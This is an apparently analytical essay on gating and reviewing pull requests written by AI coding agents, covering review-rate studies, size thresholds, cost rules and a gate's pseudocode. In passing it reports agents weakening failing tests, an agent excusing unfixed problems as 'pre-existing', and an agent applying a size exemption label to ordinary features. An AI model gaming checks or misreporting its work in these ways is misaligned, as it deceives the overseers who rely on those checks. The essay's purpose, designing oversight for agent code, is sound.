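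Unclear rules about who counts as a reviewer can distort research as well as gates. Gao and colleagues found that 1.3 percent of pull requests from agents' bot accounts closed without a comment or review from any person other than their creator, compared with 79 percent of merged agent-assisted pull requests from human accounts. Part of this gap may come from the counting method. Comments from the developer who instructed the agent count as outside feedback if a bot opened the pull request, but not if the developer opened it under their own name. The agents behind the two kinds of account also differ, and Gao and colleagues suspect that people submit easier tasks under their own names. A gate can avoid the counting problem by treating the instructing developer the same way in both cases.

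A reviewer who had no part in a change may still not know enough to judge it. A colleague from another team, for example, may not know how the shop calculates tax. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a setting that requires approval from a particular team for changes to particular files, such as two reviews from the security team for anything that handles logins. This makes the independent reviewer more likely to recognise a fault.

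### What missing records mean

The figure that best supports worries about unreviewed agent code comes from Duma and colleagues, who found no recorded review for 61.4 percent of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular public repositories. The obvious comparison is with human pull requests, and for this they had to narrow the data to repositories from which their collection also held a sample of human work. In those repositories, the agents' changes were slightly more likely to have a review than the human ones:

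| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | AI review only | Some human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, all popular repositories | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Agent, repositories with sampled human work | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| Human, the same repositories | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

The reversal comes from the choice of repositories. Narrowing the data removed 23,980 agent pull requests, about 74 percent of which had no recorded review. The 61.4 percent therefore depends heavily on projects where review of agents' work is rare, and without human pull requests from the same projects, nobody can tell whether people's changes are reviewed more often there. Duma and colleagues don't establish why review is rare. Many of these projects may have a single active maintainer, or may merge pull requests within a minute, as Dao and colleagues found among Codex's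 pull requests.

Within the shared repositories, about 70 percent of the agents' pull requests and 69 percent of the human ones had no human review. The agents' small lead came from AI reviewers. Both groups would fail a human-review requirement at nearly the same rate in these projects, which is another reason to apply one rule to everybody. However, the comparison doesn't account for size, so it can't show whether large agent changes get less attention than large human ones.

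A missing record also doesn't prove that nobody looked at the change. Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, including any that a maintainer read carefully and approved in silence. Other maintainers may have run the change on their own machines or discussed it in a chat. We therefore can't conclude that 61 percent of agents' changes went unread. A gate should still treat a missing record as a missing review, because it has no other evidence, and a colleague who has already read the change can record that in a moment.

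Bodkin and colleagues used a different counting method and found much higher rates. They included only merged pull requests and counted any formal review by a person other than the author, with or without a comment. Their October 2026 analysis covers 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI, and compares the nine months to June 2026 with the first three months of 2024. In both periods, people had reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no detected AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with detected AI use.

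That gap nearly disappears when the researchers weight each repository by its number of regular contributors. In June 2026, the unweighted review rates were 71.2 percent with detected AI use and 78.8 percent without, but the weighted rates were 78.1 and 78.2. In an invented example, one project has 100 regular contributors, another has five, and each merges 1,000 AI-assisted pull requests. If people review 80 percent of them in the large project and 60 percent in the small one, the unweighted rate is 70 percent. Weighting by contributors raises it to 79 percent because the large project gets 20 times the weight of the small one.

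The weighted result suggests that most contributors work in projects where people review AI-assisted changes as often as any others. The unweighted result is more relevant to a gate, since an unread change can do damage however few people work on the project. The problem seems to lie in a limited number of repositories with a great many changes per person.

Bodkin and colleagues found 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. By June 2026, people had reviewed only 20 percent of these accounts' merged pull requests. The rate was 44 percent in a fixed set of active repositories, so the arrival of new projects explains much of the decline in review. The researchers selected the accounts by volume and didn't check what the pull requests contained, so some accounts may just have been updating dependencies.

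In early 2024, reviewers left about four comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, that rate had fallen to 1.8 where the researchers detected no AI use and 1.4 where they did. Reviewers may be reading less closely, but the line count includes generated files, and wordier code would also lower the rate even if reviewers read just as closely. Still, the review rate can stay steady while what a review involves changes, so a gate that checks only whether a review took place would not have detected the drop in comments.

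### Whether AI review should release a change

An AI reviewer is always available, and GitHub says Copilot usually finishes a review in less than 30 seconds. By default, Copilot leaves comments that don't count as an approval. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let its approval count towards the number that a repository requires, in a public preview announced in GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

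The option to let Copilot approve pull requests is off by default. Administrators can control it for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and can limit it to certain files. If anyone pushes new commits after Copilot has approved, GitHub cancels the approval and the developer has to request another review. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, suggests that a team might let Copilot approve documentation and test files while people still approve changes to login and payment code. Documentation is a reasonable place to start, but tests are riskier than they look because agents sometimes weaken a failing test to make it pass.

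A few days before this announcement, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's reviews to very large pull requests. It also extended automatically requested reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including its own Copilot agent. A team that uses both features should check whether Copilot can approve what Copilot wrote. Even if Copilot writes and reviews a change in separate sessions, it may make the same mistake in both. For example, if the request for the spreadsheet feature leaves out the requirement that customers see only their own orders, both the writer and the reviewer may overlook it. A reviewer from another vendor might reduce this risk, but it would have the same incomplete description.

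Chowdhury and Ferdous offer the most direct comparison of AI and human review. They studied agent pull requests whose reviews contained only general comments, with no formal decision. Of the 281 pull requests with comments only from AI tools, 45.2 percent were merged, compared with 68.4 percent of the 1,176 with comments only from people. Merge rates for pull requests with both kinds of reviewer ranged from 61 to 68 percent.

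They conclude that AI tools should support human reviewers, not replace them. That may be good advice, but the merge rate is weak evidence for it. People choose which pull requests to comment on, and a maintainer with no interest in one may leave it to the AI tool and close it later. The low rate would then reflect a lack of interest that existed before any review. Merge rate can also favor the worse reviewer, since someone who approved everything would see more changes merge than someone who found serious faults and blocked those changes. The comparison also leaves out pull requests that people formally approved or sent back, which are the clearest cases of human review.

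The researchers looked for an explanation in the comments on the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that maintainers had closed without merging. In 60 percent of these, at most three comments in ten raised a substantive problem such as a crash, a security fault or poor design. But they didn't score the comments on merged pull requests or the comments that people wrote, so they can't show that poor comments led to the closures. The most common tool was GitHub's security scanner, which does a narrower job than a general reviewer. A fairer test would plant known faults in a set of changes, have people and AI tools review the same set, and count the faults each found and the false alarms each raised.

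Until a team has such results for its own code, it should not let AI review alone approve a large change. Requiring an AI review before a colleague starts reading is still worthwhile, because it may catch simple faults and save the colleague time. Better tools would strengthen the case for letting AI approve more changes, particularly those that are easy to verify, but the team would still lack a second person who knows how the code works and has agreed to take responsibility for it.

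### Testing whether anyone understands the code

Human approval can fail in the same way. If a colleague approves 1,200 lines without following them, the change passes the gate but the review hasn't helped the team. To address this, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which outside experts choose a piece of work, study it, and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help.

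They designed the audits for companies that build the most advanced AI models, where they fear that staff will lose track of how agents are changing the next model. An audit covers a meaningful unit of work, such as a new training method or a finished experiment, which might span hundreds of commits across many pull requests. The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to study the code for the audit. For about 90 minutes they ask what the work does, why the team built it that way and how it can fail. No single person has to know everything, but somebody must be able to answer questions about each important aspect.

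The auditors then pass the work, pass it with conditions or fail it. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands what it built. Individuals face no penalty, because people who feared one would hide what they didn't know. Teams can appeal, and repeated failures bring wider restrictions.

Auditors can't examine everything, so they rely on sampling. If a share *f* of a company's work would fail, and the auditors pick *n* pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

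> 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Auditors need 22 audits for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rate is 10 percent, and 45 if it is 5 percent. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the auditors recognise every one they meet, which is optimistic for a method nobody has yet tried in practice.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. The auditors would spend roughly 1,000 hours in total, or about 45 per audit, and the staff would spend 150, or about 7 per audit. These figures exclude the auditors' introduction to the company and its systems. The auditors need to be as expert as the people they question, and few such people are available. An auditor who depends on the company for money or access may also hesitate to fail it. If the pilot found no gaps, the company couldn't tell whether its staff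 understood everything or the audits were too easy.

Comprehension audits are too expensive to require for every pull request, and Bodkin and colleagues leave their use in ordinary software companies to later research. The audits also don't establish that a change was independently reviewed, because a team can pass if the developers who directed the agent understand the work, even if nobody else read it before the merge. An ordinary team could adapt the idea with little effort by picking one large approved change each month and asking both the developer who requested it and the colleague who approved it to explain how it works. If the approver of the spreadsheet feature can't say what stops one customer from downloading another's orders, the team has learned something about its approvals that the review record wouldn't show.

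## Choosing the thresholds

The 500-line limit in the examples is a common choice. Other published limits range from 50 to 1,000 lines, and hardly any are based on data about which changes later failed. A team can start with one of these limits, but it needs its own data to learn how many changes will be held for review and whether reviewing them is worth the time.

### Where the published limits come from

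Google's *Small CLs* says that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a changelist (CL), the company's term for a proposed change, and that 1,000 is usually too large. The reviewer decides whether a change is too large and may reject it for its size alone. Google mainly asks that each change do one self-contained thing, which a line count doesn't measure. A Google handout on the same subject says that some changes can't be small, since altering one widely used function may mean editing dozens of files at once.

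The Kubernetes project, which develops a system for running software across many machines, uses a program to label every pull request by the number of lines changed, excluding generated files. The six labels range from XS for under 10 lines to XXL for 1,000 or more, with the other boundaries at 30, 100 and 500. The project's list of labels doesn't explain why these numbers were chosen. According to Kubernetes' *Pull Request Process*, the labels help members decide whether to run the tests on an outsider's pull request, so a spelling fix is tested at once while an XXL feature may wait. The project also bans large AI-generated pull requests but doesn't specify how many lines count as large, so no gate could enforce the ban as written.

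The limits of 200 and 400 lines come from a study at Cisco that ended in May 2006. Smart Bear, which sold the review software Cisco used, analysed the data and described the results in the trade publication CMCrossroads. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product before it joined the shared code. The software recorded the lines, hours and defects in 2,500 reviews. Smart Bear compared the size of each review with its defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines. Density fell steeply above 200 lines, so the company called 200 a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. It also advised reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes at a time.

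Defect density is a doubtful measure of how well people review. Suppose reviewers find 8 defects in a 200-line change and 12 in a 600-line one. Density halves, from 40 to 20 defects per thousand lines. They may have read the larger change less carefully, or it may have had fewer defects per line. Density counts only the defects that reviewers found, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. The 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 each, which suggests that some were enormous and perhaps full of text that nobody would read line by line. The article refers readers to a book for the statistical methods.

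Later sources use these numbers without the reservations. SmartBear, as the company now spells its name, promotes a white paper with the claim that defect density is almost zero above 400 lines, which is stronger than anything in the 2006 article. In *pr-sizer*, the developer mattdowdell cites the study in support of a labelling tool with boundaries at 200, 400 and 800 lines. LinearB, which sells software for tracking development teams, gives similar figures in its customer guide, *Managing Large Pull Requests*. In it, Silverstone warns that reviews slow down above 400 lines and that the risk is very high above 800. He also suggests an extra reviewer above 10 files. He credits "studies" without naming them.

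Even less evidence supports the 500-line limit. Rig Research's *PR shape* (2026) describes a project whose gate blocks any pull request with more than 500 added and deleted lines or more than 20 files, but gives no basis for either number. It does report one test of splitting, in which the project submitted the same feature twice, once as a single pull request of 554 lines and once as two of 320 and 184. The project's automated reviewer approved the single version without comment and found three problems in the split version.

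This example covers only one feature and one reviewer. Only one of the three problems was a fault in how the code worked, but it was serious because the new alert would have missed the kind of incident that prompted the team to build it. The others were test files in the wrong folder and a missing line in a description. The label that let the single pull request past the size limit also switched off the check for that line, so size does not explain why the omission went unnoticed.

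Dao and colleagues, who built the circuit breaker, also set their threshold at 500 lines, but they count only added lines. They would not flag a change that adds 450 lines and deletes 300, though it would exceed Rig Research's limit. Their results don't support 500 over other thresholds.

Graphite, which sells code review software, recommends a median change of 50 lines in *The ideal PR is 50 lines long* because larger changes take longer to merge, get poorer reviews and are more likely to need a revert. Half the changes from a team that meets this target will exceed the median, so it can't serve as a gate's limit. Teams that write small changes may also differ in other ways that affect these outcomes, such as experience or the kind of product they build.

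| Source | Number | What happens above it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 100 lines usually fine, 1,000 usually too large | The reviewer decides | Reviewers' judgment |
| Kubernetes | 10, 30, 100, 500 and 1,000 lines | A different label | None stated |
| Smart Bear's study at Cisco | 200 lines, at most 400 | Advice to split | Human reading limits |
| Silverstone | 400 and 800 lines, 10 files | A warning or an extra reviewer | Unnamed studies |
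| Rig Research | 500 lines or 20 files | The gate blocks the change | None stated |
| Dao and colleagues | 500 added lines | A flag for maintainers | None stated |
| Graphite | A median of 50 lines | Advice | Outcomes, including reverts |

A team that adopts a size limit from elsewhere also needs to count lines the same way. Span, a product that measures developers' work, counts an edited line once, while GitHub counts it twice, according to Span's documentation page *PR Size (p75)*. A limit of 400 lines by Span's count can therefore correspond to anywhere from 400 to 800 by GitHub's.

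### Evidence from later bug fixes

The largest recent study of outcomes, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), measures size in files. It covers 330,343 merged pull requests, each with at least two files, from 182 GitHub projects. If the next pull request to touch a file contained a bug fix to that file, the researchers concluded that the earlier review had probably missed a bug.

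Small pull requests had a higher rate of later fixes than some larger ones. The rate was above 60 percent for pull requests with two or three files, fell to 35.1 percent at ten files, and was back above 59 percent at twenty or more. The researchers suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context to judge them, while large ones may contain too much to review carefully. They warn against treating ten files as an ideal.

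Their warning is sensible, because the measure is loose. By this measure, more than half of all files had a bug that review missed, which is hard to believe. The researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in commit messages, and a later fix may correct a fault much older than the change before it. Small pull requests may also cluster in files that somebody is already repairing, where the next change is likely to be another fix. The association with size was weak in any case. These results don't support any particular limit, but they are evidence against assuming that a change is safe because it is small.

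The same data is better evidence about reviewers' attention. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that any given file would receive a comment fell by about 8.7 percent. At that rate, a file's odds in a 20-file change are about a fifth of its odds in a 2-file change. Part of this drop could occur even if reviewers read everything, since large changes often include routine edits that need no comment. Rahman and colleagues cite a more direct experiment, in which the 106 participants were 64 percent more likely to find a bug when it was in the first file of a change than when it was in the last.

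How people read is therefore a stronger reason for a size limit than what goes wrong later. Reading limits should apply to agent-authored changes too, because the reviewer is still a person. They indicate when a review is likely to be poor, but not how small a change must be to need no review.

### Setting a limit from local data

A team can begin with the changes it merged over the past few months. It measures each one the same way the gate will, excluding lock files and moved code, and plots how many there are of each size. The team can then see what share of them any given limit would have held, and whether its reviewers have enough hours to review that share.

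In the circuit breaker study, Dao and colleagues divided 6,727 agent pull requests into four nearly equal groups by size, with cuts at 51, 124 and 324 lines. Suppose a team produces 100 unreviewed agent-authored changes a week with the same spread of sizes, and its reviewers read 400 lines an hour, the lower of Smart Bear's two speeds.

| Limit | Changes held per week | Reading time per week |
|---|---|---|
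| 324 lines | 25 | At least 20 hours |
| 124 lines | 50 | At least 28 hours |
| 51 lines | 75 | At least 31 hours |

The reading times are minimums, calculated as if every change were the smallest in its group. Twenty-five changes of 324 lines come to 8,100 lines, or about 20 hours, but the true figure could be far higher if a few changes run to thousands of lines. Lowering the limit from 324 to 51 triples the number of holds but adds only 11 to 28 hours of reading, because the extra changes are smaller. This calculation doesn't include the effect of interrupting reviewers 50 more times a week.

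The study also gives a rough idea of what each limit would miss. Dao and colleagues reported how many pull requests were high-effort (drew a lot of discussion) among the fifth that their model ranked highest in each size group. Their percentages imply about 12 such pull requests under 51 lines, 48 between 51 and 124, and 170 between 124 and 324. A limit of 324 lines would therefore let through at least 230 high-effort pull requests, and a limit of 124 at least 60. Lowering the limit from 324 to 124 looks worthwhile if the team wants to catch high-effort pull requests early. Lowering it again to 51 would hold another 1,666 pull requests and catch perhaps a few dozen more high-effort ones. A team that cares about failures would have to repeat the estimate with its own incidents, and pull request sizes in a company may be distributed very differently from those in public projects.

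If the team's reviewers can spare 30 hours a week, they may be able to keep up with a limit of 324 lines, but almost certainly not 124. Changes below 324 lines may still be unsafe to leave unread. If they are, the team needs more reviewers or fewer changes.

Before the limit takes effect, the gate should run for a few weeks without blocking anything, recording only what it would have done. Existing tools make this easy. CodelyTV's *PR Size Labeler*, for instance, labels pull requests by size and blocks the largest only if the team turns that option on. The trial shows how many changes the gate would hold and how long they would have waited for a reviewer. Someone should also read a sample of those changes. If they are mostly lock files or renamed functions, the problem is how the gate measures size, and raising the limit won't fix it.

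A few weeks is too short to learn much about failures. If *n* changes pass without a single failure, the team can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below about

> 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 changes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. The team would need about 1,000 small changes without a failure to show that such changes fail less than 0.3 percent of the time. It can base its first limit on workload, but it needs months of data linking merged changes to later incidents before it can base one on risk.

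The team then adjusts the limit as the data comes in. Span's default target is for three-quarters of a week's pull requests to have 1,000 lines or fewer, and Span says many teams tighten this once they see their own distribution. A team can reasonably use a percentile to pick the starting number, but the gate shouldn't recalculate that number automatically. If agents begin to write longer changes, as they appear to have done in DX's figures, a limit that tracked the 75th percentile would rise too, and the gate would keep holding a quarter of the changes, however large they became. With a fixed limit, the gate would hold more of them, and the team would notice the increase.

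Dao and colleagues suggest introducing a gate gradually, starting with risky files, such as dependency lists and automated test settings. This is good advice because a badly set limit would then affect fewer people. They also suggest calibrating the gate for each agent so that it doesn't reject a new agent's work wholesale. Separate limits would be fairer to agents that write wordy code, but developers could then choose whichever agent had the highest limit. It seems better to compare failure rates by agent and keep one limit for all.

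Once the gate is blocking changes, the team should plot the sizes of changes again. If many now fall between 450 and 500 lines, people or agents are keeping their changes just under the limit, and the team will depend more on the running total of unreviewed lines.

### When a review is worth its cost

Reading capacity sets a lower bound on the limit. To find out which changes deserve the time, a team can compare the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent. Let *p* be the chance that a change causes a failure, *L* the average loss if it does, *d* the chance that a review catches the fault first, and *c* the cost of the review, including the delay. If the change ships without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With a review, the team pays *c* and still loses *L* whenever the change is faulty and the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. The review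 is worth its cost when that second amount is smaller, which simplifies to

> *p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

The three cases below use invented numbers, with a loss of $20,000 per failure.

| Change | *p* | Expected loss without review | *d* | Loss that review prevents | *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 lines | 0.3% | $60 | 0.7 | $42 | $73 | Pass |
| 800 lines | 4% | $800 | 0.5 | $400 | $300 | Review |
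| 5,000 lines | 10% | $2,000 | 0.15 | $300 | $900 | Split it or verify it another way |

The 60-line change passes because even a careful reviewer would save only $42 on average. The 800-line change is worth reading, although half of its expected loss remains afterwards. The 5,000-line change has by far the highest expected loss, but reviewing it would cost $900, which is $600 more than the review would save, because a person reading that many lines will miss nearly everything. If the gate required only an approval, the team would pay for that review and then ship the change with $1,700 of expected loss remaining.

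Splitting the 5,000 lines into equal parts doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the team makes ten parts of 500 lines, each with a 1 percent chance of failure. Even if a reviewer now catches half the faults, each review prevents only $100 of loss. Each review would cost about $200, estimated by linear interpolation between the costs of the 60-line and 800-line reviews.

Splitting a change helps when it separates the dangerous part from the rest. If 600 of the 5,000 lines handle payments and account for 8 of the 10 percentage points of risk, reading those 600 lines prevents $800 of loss for less than $300. The other 4,400 lines carry an expected loss of only $400, which a cheaper check may reduce, such as running the old and new versions on last month's orders and comparing the results.

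The rule assumes the change will ship either way. If the 5,000-line change would earn the shop only $1,500, the team shouldn't ship it at an expected loss of $2,000, with or without a review. Kubernetes applies a similar test by judgment, and its reviewers may close a pull request if reviewing it properly would be more trouble than the change is worth.

The answers depend heavily on the inputs. A review of the 800-line change breaks even at a failure rate of 3 percent, and few teams could tell 3 percent from 4. If 16 of 400 similar changes had failed, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2.5 to 6.4 percent. The detection rate *d* is even harder to know, unless the team plants faults and counts how many its reviewers find. The average loss can be misleading, because one leak of customer data may cost more than a hundred ordinary failures. The rule also undervalues review because it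 leaves out the benefit of having a second person who knows the code.

Even so, the rule shows when a limit is too lax. If *p*, *d* and *c* all change linearly between the 60-line and 800-line cases, review becomes worth its cost at about 150 lines. A team with these numbers and a 500-line limit would skip many worthwhile reviews, and would save money by hiring another reviewer.

Sensitive code needs a lower limit because its failures cost more. If the 60-line change were in the shop's login system and a failure there cost $200,000, the same $73 review would prevent an average of $420 in losses. At a failure rate of 0.3 percent, reviewing that change is worthwhile if a failure would cost more than about $35,000.

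### Combining size and review status

The table below gives a starting policy based on these arguments. Sensitive code means code where a small mistake can do a lot of damage, such as logins, permissions and payments, and the settings that control the tests and the gate itself. Size is the adjusted count of lines to read. A second check is evidence other than reading, such as the comparison of old and new results. Every change that passes without independent review still adds to its component's running total, and that total can override a pass.

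| Change | No review, or AI review only | Stale approval | Silent independent approval | Independent approval with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code, up to 100 lines | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ordinary code, 101 to 500 lines | Pass, and read a sample after merging | Pass, and read a sample after merging | Pass | Pass |
| Ordinary code, 501 to 1,000 lines | Hold | Hold | Pass | Pass |
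| Ordinary code, over 1,000 lines | Hold | Hold | Hold for a note on what the reviewer checked | Pass after a second check |
| Sensitive code, up to 100 lines | Hold | Hold | Pass | Pass |
| Sensitive code, 101 to 500 lines | Hold | Hold | Hold for a note on what the reviewer checked | Pass |
| Sensitive code, over 500 lines | Hold | Hold | Hold for a note on what the reviewer checked | Pass after a second check |

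This policy is stricter than the simple rule in two cases. The shop's 1,200-line spreadsheet feature would need a second check even after a colleague had approved it with comments, unless the developer split it. A two-line edit that removes a permission check would no longer pass unread.

The cells with a second check have the best support. The experiment with 106 participants and the Cisco data both suggest that reviewers miss more as a change grows, though neither involved agent-authored code. The boundaries at 500 and 1,000 lines fit the reading limits only loosely, and 400 or 600 would be as defensible as 500. At Smart Bear's top speed, 500 lines take one hour and 1,000 take two, and the company advises reviewers to stop before two hours.

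Holding changes with stale approvals follows from what an approval covers, so it needs no experiment. Holding sensitive changes of any size follows from the cost rule only if failures in those changes cost more, which a team can check against its own incidents. The decisions not to count AI review as review and to ask for a note are judgments.

Letting ordinary changes of up to 500 lines merge unread is the least certain choice in the table. No study described here shows that such changes are safe, and the break-even point is about 150 lines with the invented figures. The limit is 500 because many teams couldn't read every change above 150 lines, so a team whose reviewers have time to read more should lower this limit first.

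## Where the rule is enforced and how exceptions work

A team can check a change at six points between the developer's request and production. Problems take the least effort to fix at the early points, but the agent or the developer can often bypass the checks there.

| Point | What a check can use | When the developer hears of a problem | What it can't guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | The request, before any code exists | Before the work starts | That the agent follows them |
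| During the session | Unfinished edits and the commands the agent runs | Within seconds | That every agent runs with the check switched on |
| Before a commit | The edits the agent is about to save | Within seconds or minutes | That nobody skips the check |
| On the server, after a push | All the commits on the branch | Within minutes | That a failure stops the merge |
| The merge rule | The whole pull request, its author and its reviews | Once the work is finished, often hours later | That no code reaches production by another route |
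| Deployment | Everything merged since the last release | Hours or days after the merge | That nobody has built on the code already |

### From instructions to deployment

Instructions usually sit in a text file that the agent reads at the start of a session. One instruction might be to plan any feature over 500 lines as several pull requests. Written instructions are the easiest way to prevent an oversized change, but agents don't always follow them. *GenAI-based development platform* (Richardson, 2026) describes a checklist that requires Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, to run quality checks before each commit and fix any problems. The agent often tried to justify leaving problems in place, for example by calling them "pre-existing".

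A check during the session doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Many agents can run a program after each edit, and the team could use one to report that a change has reached 450 lines while it is still easy to divide. The team can also limit what the agent can do. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes running dozens of agents on one machine, where some of the project's tests wrote gigabytes to disk or started about 10,000 processes. He found that this "needed stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system cap memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

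Git can also run a script, called a pre-commit hook, on the developer's machine whenever someone tries to save a commit. Richardson's hook repeats most of his checklist, runs the tests and searches for passwords and keys left in the code. It runs even if the agent forgets the checklist. However, it normally checks one commit at a time, so a large feature saved in small commits would pass unless the hook compared the whole branch with the main branch. It also can't check for a review, because nobody else has seen the code yet, and Git lets users skip it. Richardson says that Claude Code hasn't tried to bypass this hook, but he keeps two later checks in case it does.

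Pushing sends the commits to the shared server, which can run the same checks on its own machines, so skipping the hook no longer avoids them. But the settings for these checks often live in the codebase, and a branch can contain an edited copy. Under GitHub's guide, reviewers should look for lowered test-coverage requirements, skipped tests and new conditions on when a check runs, and block the merge until somebody justifies any weakening of the automated checks. A gate that takes its program and settings from the main branch avoids part of this problem.

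A failed check on the server is only a warning until the merge rule requires it to pass. In *AI governance for coding agents*, a guide from the AI review vendor CodeRabbit, Gubitosa (2026) explains that listing code owners in a file on GitHub doesn't make their approval compulsory unless the team turns on that requirement separately. GitHub can also accept a required check that the server skipped. Gubitosa therefore suggests opening a test pull request that removes a permission check from the code, confirming that the server blocks it, and repeating the test with every coding tool the team uses.

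Deployment is the last chance to stop a change and the only point where code that bypassed the merge rule can be caught, such as a commit an administrator pushed directly to the main branch. The deployment program can refuse to build a release if any commit in it lacks a recorded pass. One missing record could then delay a batch of unrelated changes, so this check works better as a backstop than as the main gate. Gubitosa also advises keeping the deployment account separate from development accounts. Otherwise, an agent with a developer's credentials might be able to deploy code without merging it.

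The team should run the same gate program at several of these points, so that the developer sees the same count each time. An agent warned at 450 lines that it is near the limit can finish one part and start another, while an agent first warned at 1,200 lines has to split up finished code. But the early checks can only be advisory, because whoever controls a machine can switch off the checks on it, and an agent on a developer's machine often has the developer's permissions.

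The binding decision should come from a server where neither the agent nor the author can edit the gate, its settings or its records. This is impossible in a one-person project because the author is also the administrator, so the gate is only a reminder.

### The gate as a program

The following pseudocode applies the policy table from the discussion of thresholds:

```
gate(change):
    insiders = everyone who wrote part of the change
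               or instructed an agent that did

    if change is agent-authored and does not name who instructed the agent:
        return REFUSE, "name the person who instructed the agent"
    if change edits the gate's settings together with other code:
        return REFUSE, "submit the settings separately"

    size      = lines to read, latest version against main branch
    sensitive = change touches sensitive code
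    approval  = approval of the latest version by a person
                who is not in insiders

    if approval is missing:
        if sensitive or size > 500 or running total would pass its limit:
            return HOLD, "find an independent reviewer"
        return PASS

    if size > (100 if sensitive else 1000) and approval has no comment:
        return HOLD, "reviewer must say what they checked"
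    if size > (500 if sensitive else 1000) and second check is missing:
        return HOLD, "add a second check"
    return PASS
```

Authorship determines whose approval counts here but doesn't change the size limits. If the gate refuses a change, no reviewer can release it as it stands, so the developer has to correct the submission. The gate holds a change that may be fine if it lacks the evidence to pass it.

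Suppose an agent submits the shop's 1,200-line spreadsheet feature:

| Event | Gate's answer |
|---|---|
| The agent opens the pull request from a shared bot account without naming who asked for it | Refuse |
| The developer adds their name | Hold for an independent reviewer |
| The developer approves the change | Hold for an independent reviewer |
| A colleague approves it without a comment | Hold for a comment |
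| The colleague writes that they tried to download another customer's orders and couldn't | Hold for a second check |
| An automated comparison shows that the spreadsheets match last month's order records | Pass |
| The agent pushes 40 more lines to resolve a merge conflict | Hold for an independent reviewer |
| The colleague reads the 40 lines and approves with a comment, and the comparison runs again | Pass |

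The hold after the merge conflict works only if the gate ties each result to an exact version of the code. Git computes each commit's identifier from the commit's contents and history. The gate can store the identifier of the version it passed, and the server can block any other version from merging. If the gate stored only the pull request number, code added after the pass could be merged without being checked.

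### What to do with a held change

The simplest way to release a held change is to find a reviewer. The gate can show who owns the code and how many lines they would have to read.

A developer can split a change that is too large to review well. GitHub's guide suggests asking for a smaller pull request when the current one touches more than five unrelated files or the reviewer can't state its purpose in one sentence. At Rig Research, a change over the size limit must be split if it touches both the directory that holds the program's rules and the directory that connects those rules to the outside world. The gate's message includes a suggested split. The project also opens a separate ticket for the first part and keeps the original ticket open until the last part merges, so nobody mistakes a half-finished feature for a complete one.

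The parts often depend on one another. The spreadsheet feature might divide into shared code for formatting dates, a function that turns orders into a spreadsheet, and a web page that checks who the user is and offers the download. Instead of waiting for each part to merge, the developer can stack them by starting each pull request from the branch of the one below it. The reviewer then sees only what each pull request adds. The gate has to measure size against the branch below, because comparing with the main branch would count the lower parts again.

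Stacking has drawbacks. A correction to the bottom pull request changes the code beneath the others, so colleagues may have to approve those again. The pull requests also have to merge in order, and a long stack can get stuck, like the rewrite at Google Cloud that Boonstra described, in which each part was waiting for another.

Splitting can also lower the count without making the change easier to understand. Suppose an agent rewrites the shop's product search in 1,200 lines and divides the files alphabetically into three pull requests of 400 lines. The first might contain the code that stores search results for reuse, while the third contains the code that clears them when a price changes. Someone reviewing only one of these couldn't tell whether customers would see old prices. A useful part passes the tests by itself and has a purpose that its author can state in a sentence. The gate can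 run the tests, but a person has to judge the purpose.

The running total of unreviewed lines removes most of the advantage of splitting a change this way, because the gate would hold the second part until a colleague had read the first two. Parts in different components would escape this because each component has its own total, so the gate should also total the unreviewed lines for each ticket.

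Even then, the running total doesn't help if three colleagues each approve one part of a feature, because every line counts as reviewed even though nobody has considered the feature as a whole. One of them should read the combined change before the team turns the feature on.

### Exemptions for planned large changes

Some changes are large for good reasons, and reading them line by line would be a poor use of a reviewer's time. An exemption should instead require evidence suited to the kind of change.

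If an agent renames a function in 100 files one edit at a time, a colleague has to check every edit. If the agent instead writes a short program that makes the edits, the colleague can read the program, run it on the old code and confirm that the result matches the pull request exactly, as they would for generated files.

A migration moves data or code to a new structure, such as one that stores customers' first and last names separately. The database and the code that uses it may have to change together, which makes it difficult to split the migration into smaller changes. The team can rehearse the migration on a copy of the real data, check the results and practise reversing it. A colleague should still read the code that converts each record, because a fault there can damage data that reverting the code won't restore.

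An exemption can become a routine way around the gate, as it did at Rig Research. The project had a label, "large-pr-ok", for migrations, mechanical rewrites, dependency updates and generated code, but used it on ordinary features that it could have divided cleanly. After comparing the same feature submitted whole and in two parts, the project wrote a list of questions that the coordinating agent must answer before applying the label, and asked for a one-line justification.

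Those changes may not be enough, because the gate doesn't check that the justification exists, and the agent trying to merge the work still decides whether the exemption applies. It would be safer if only an independent person could grant an exemption, and if the exemption lifted only the size limit.

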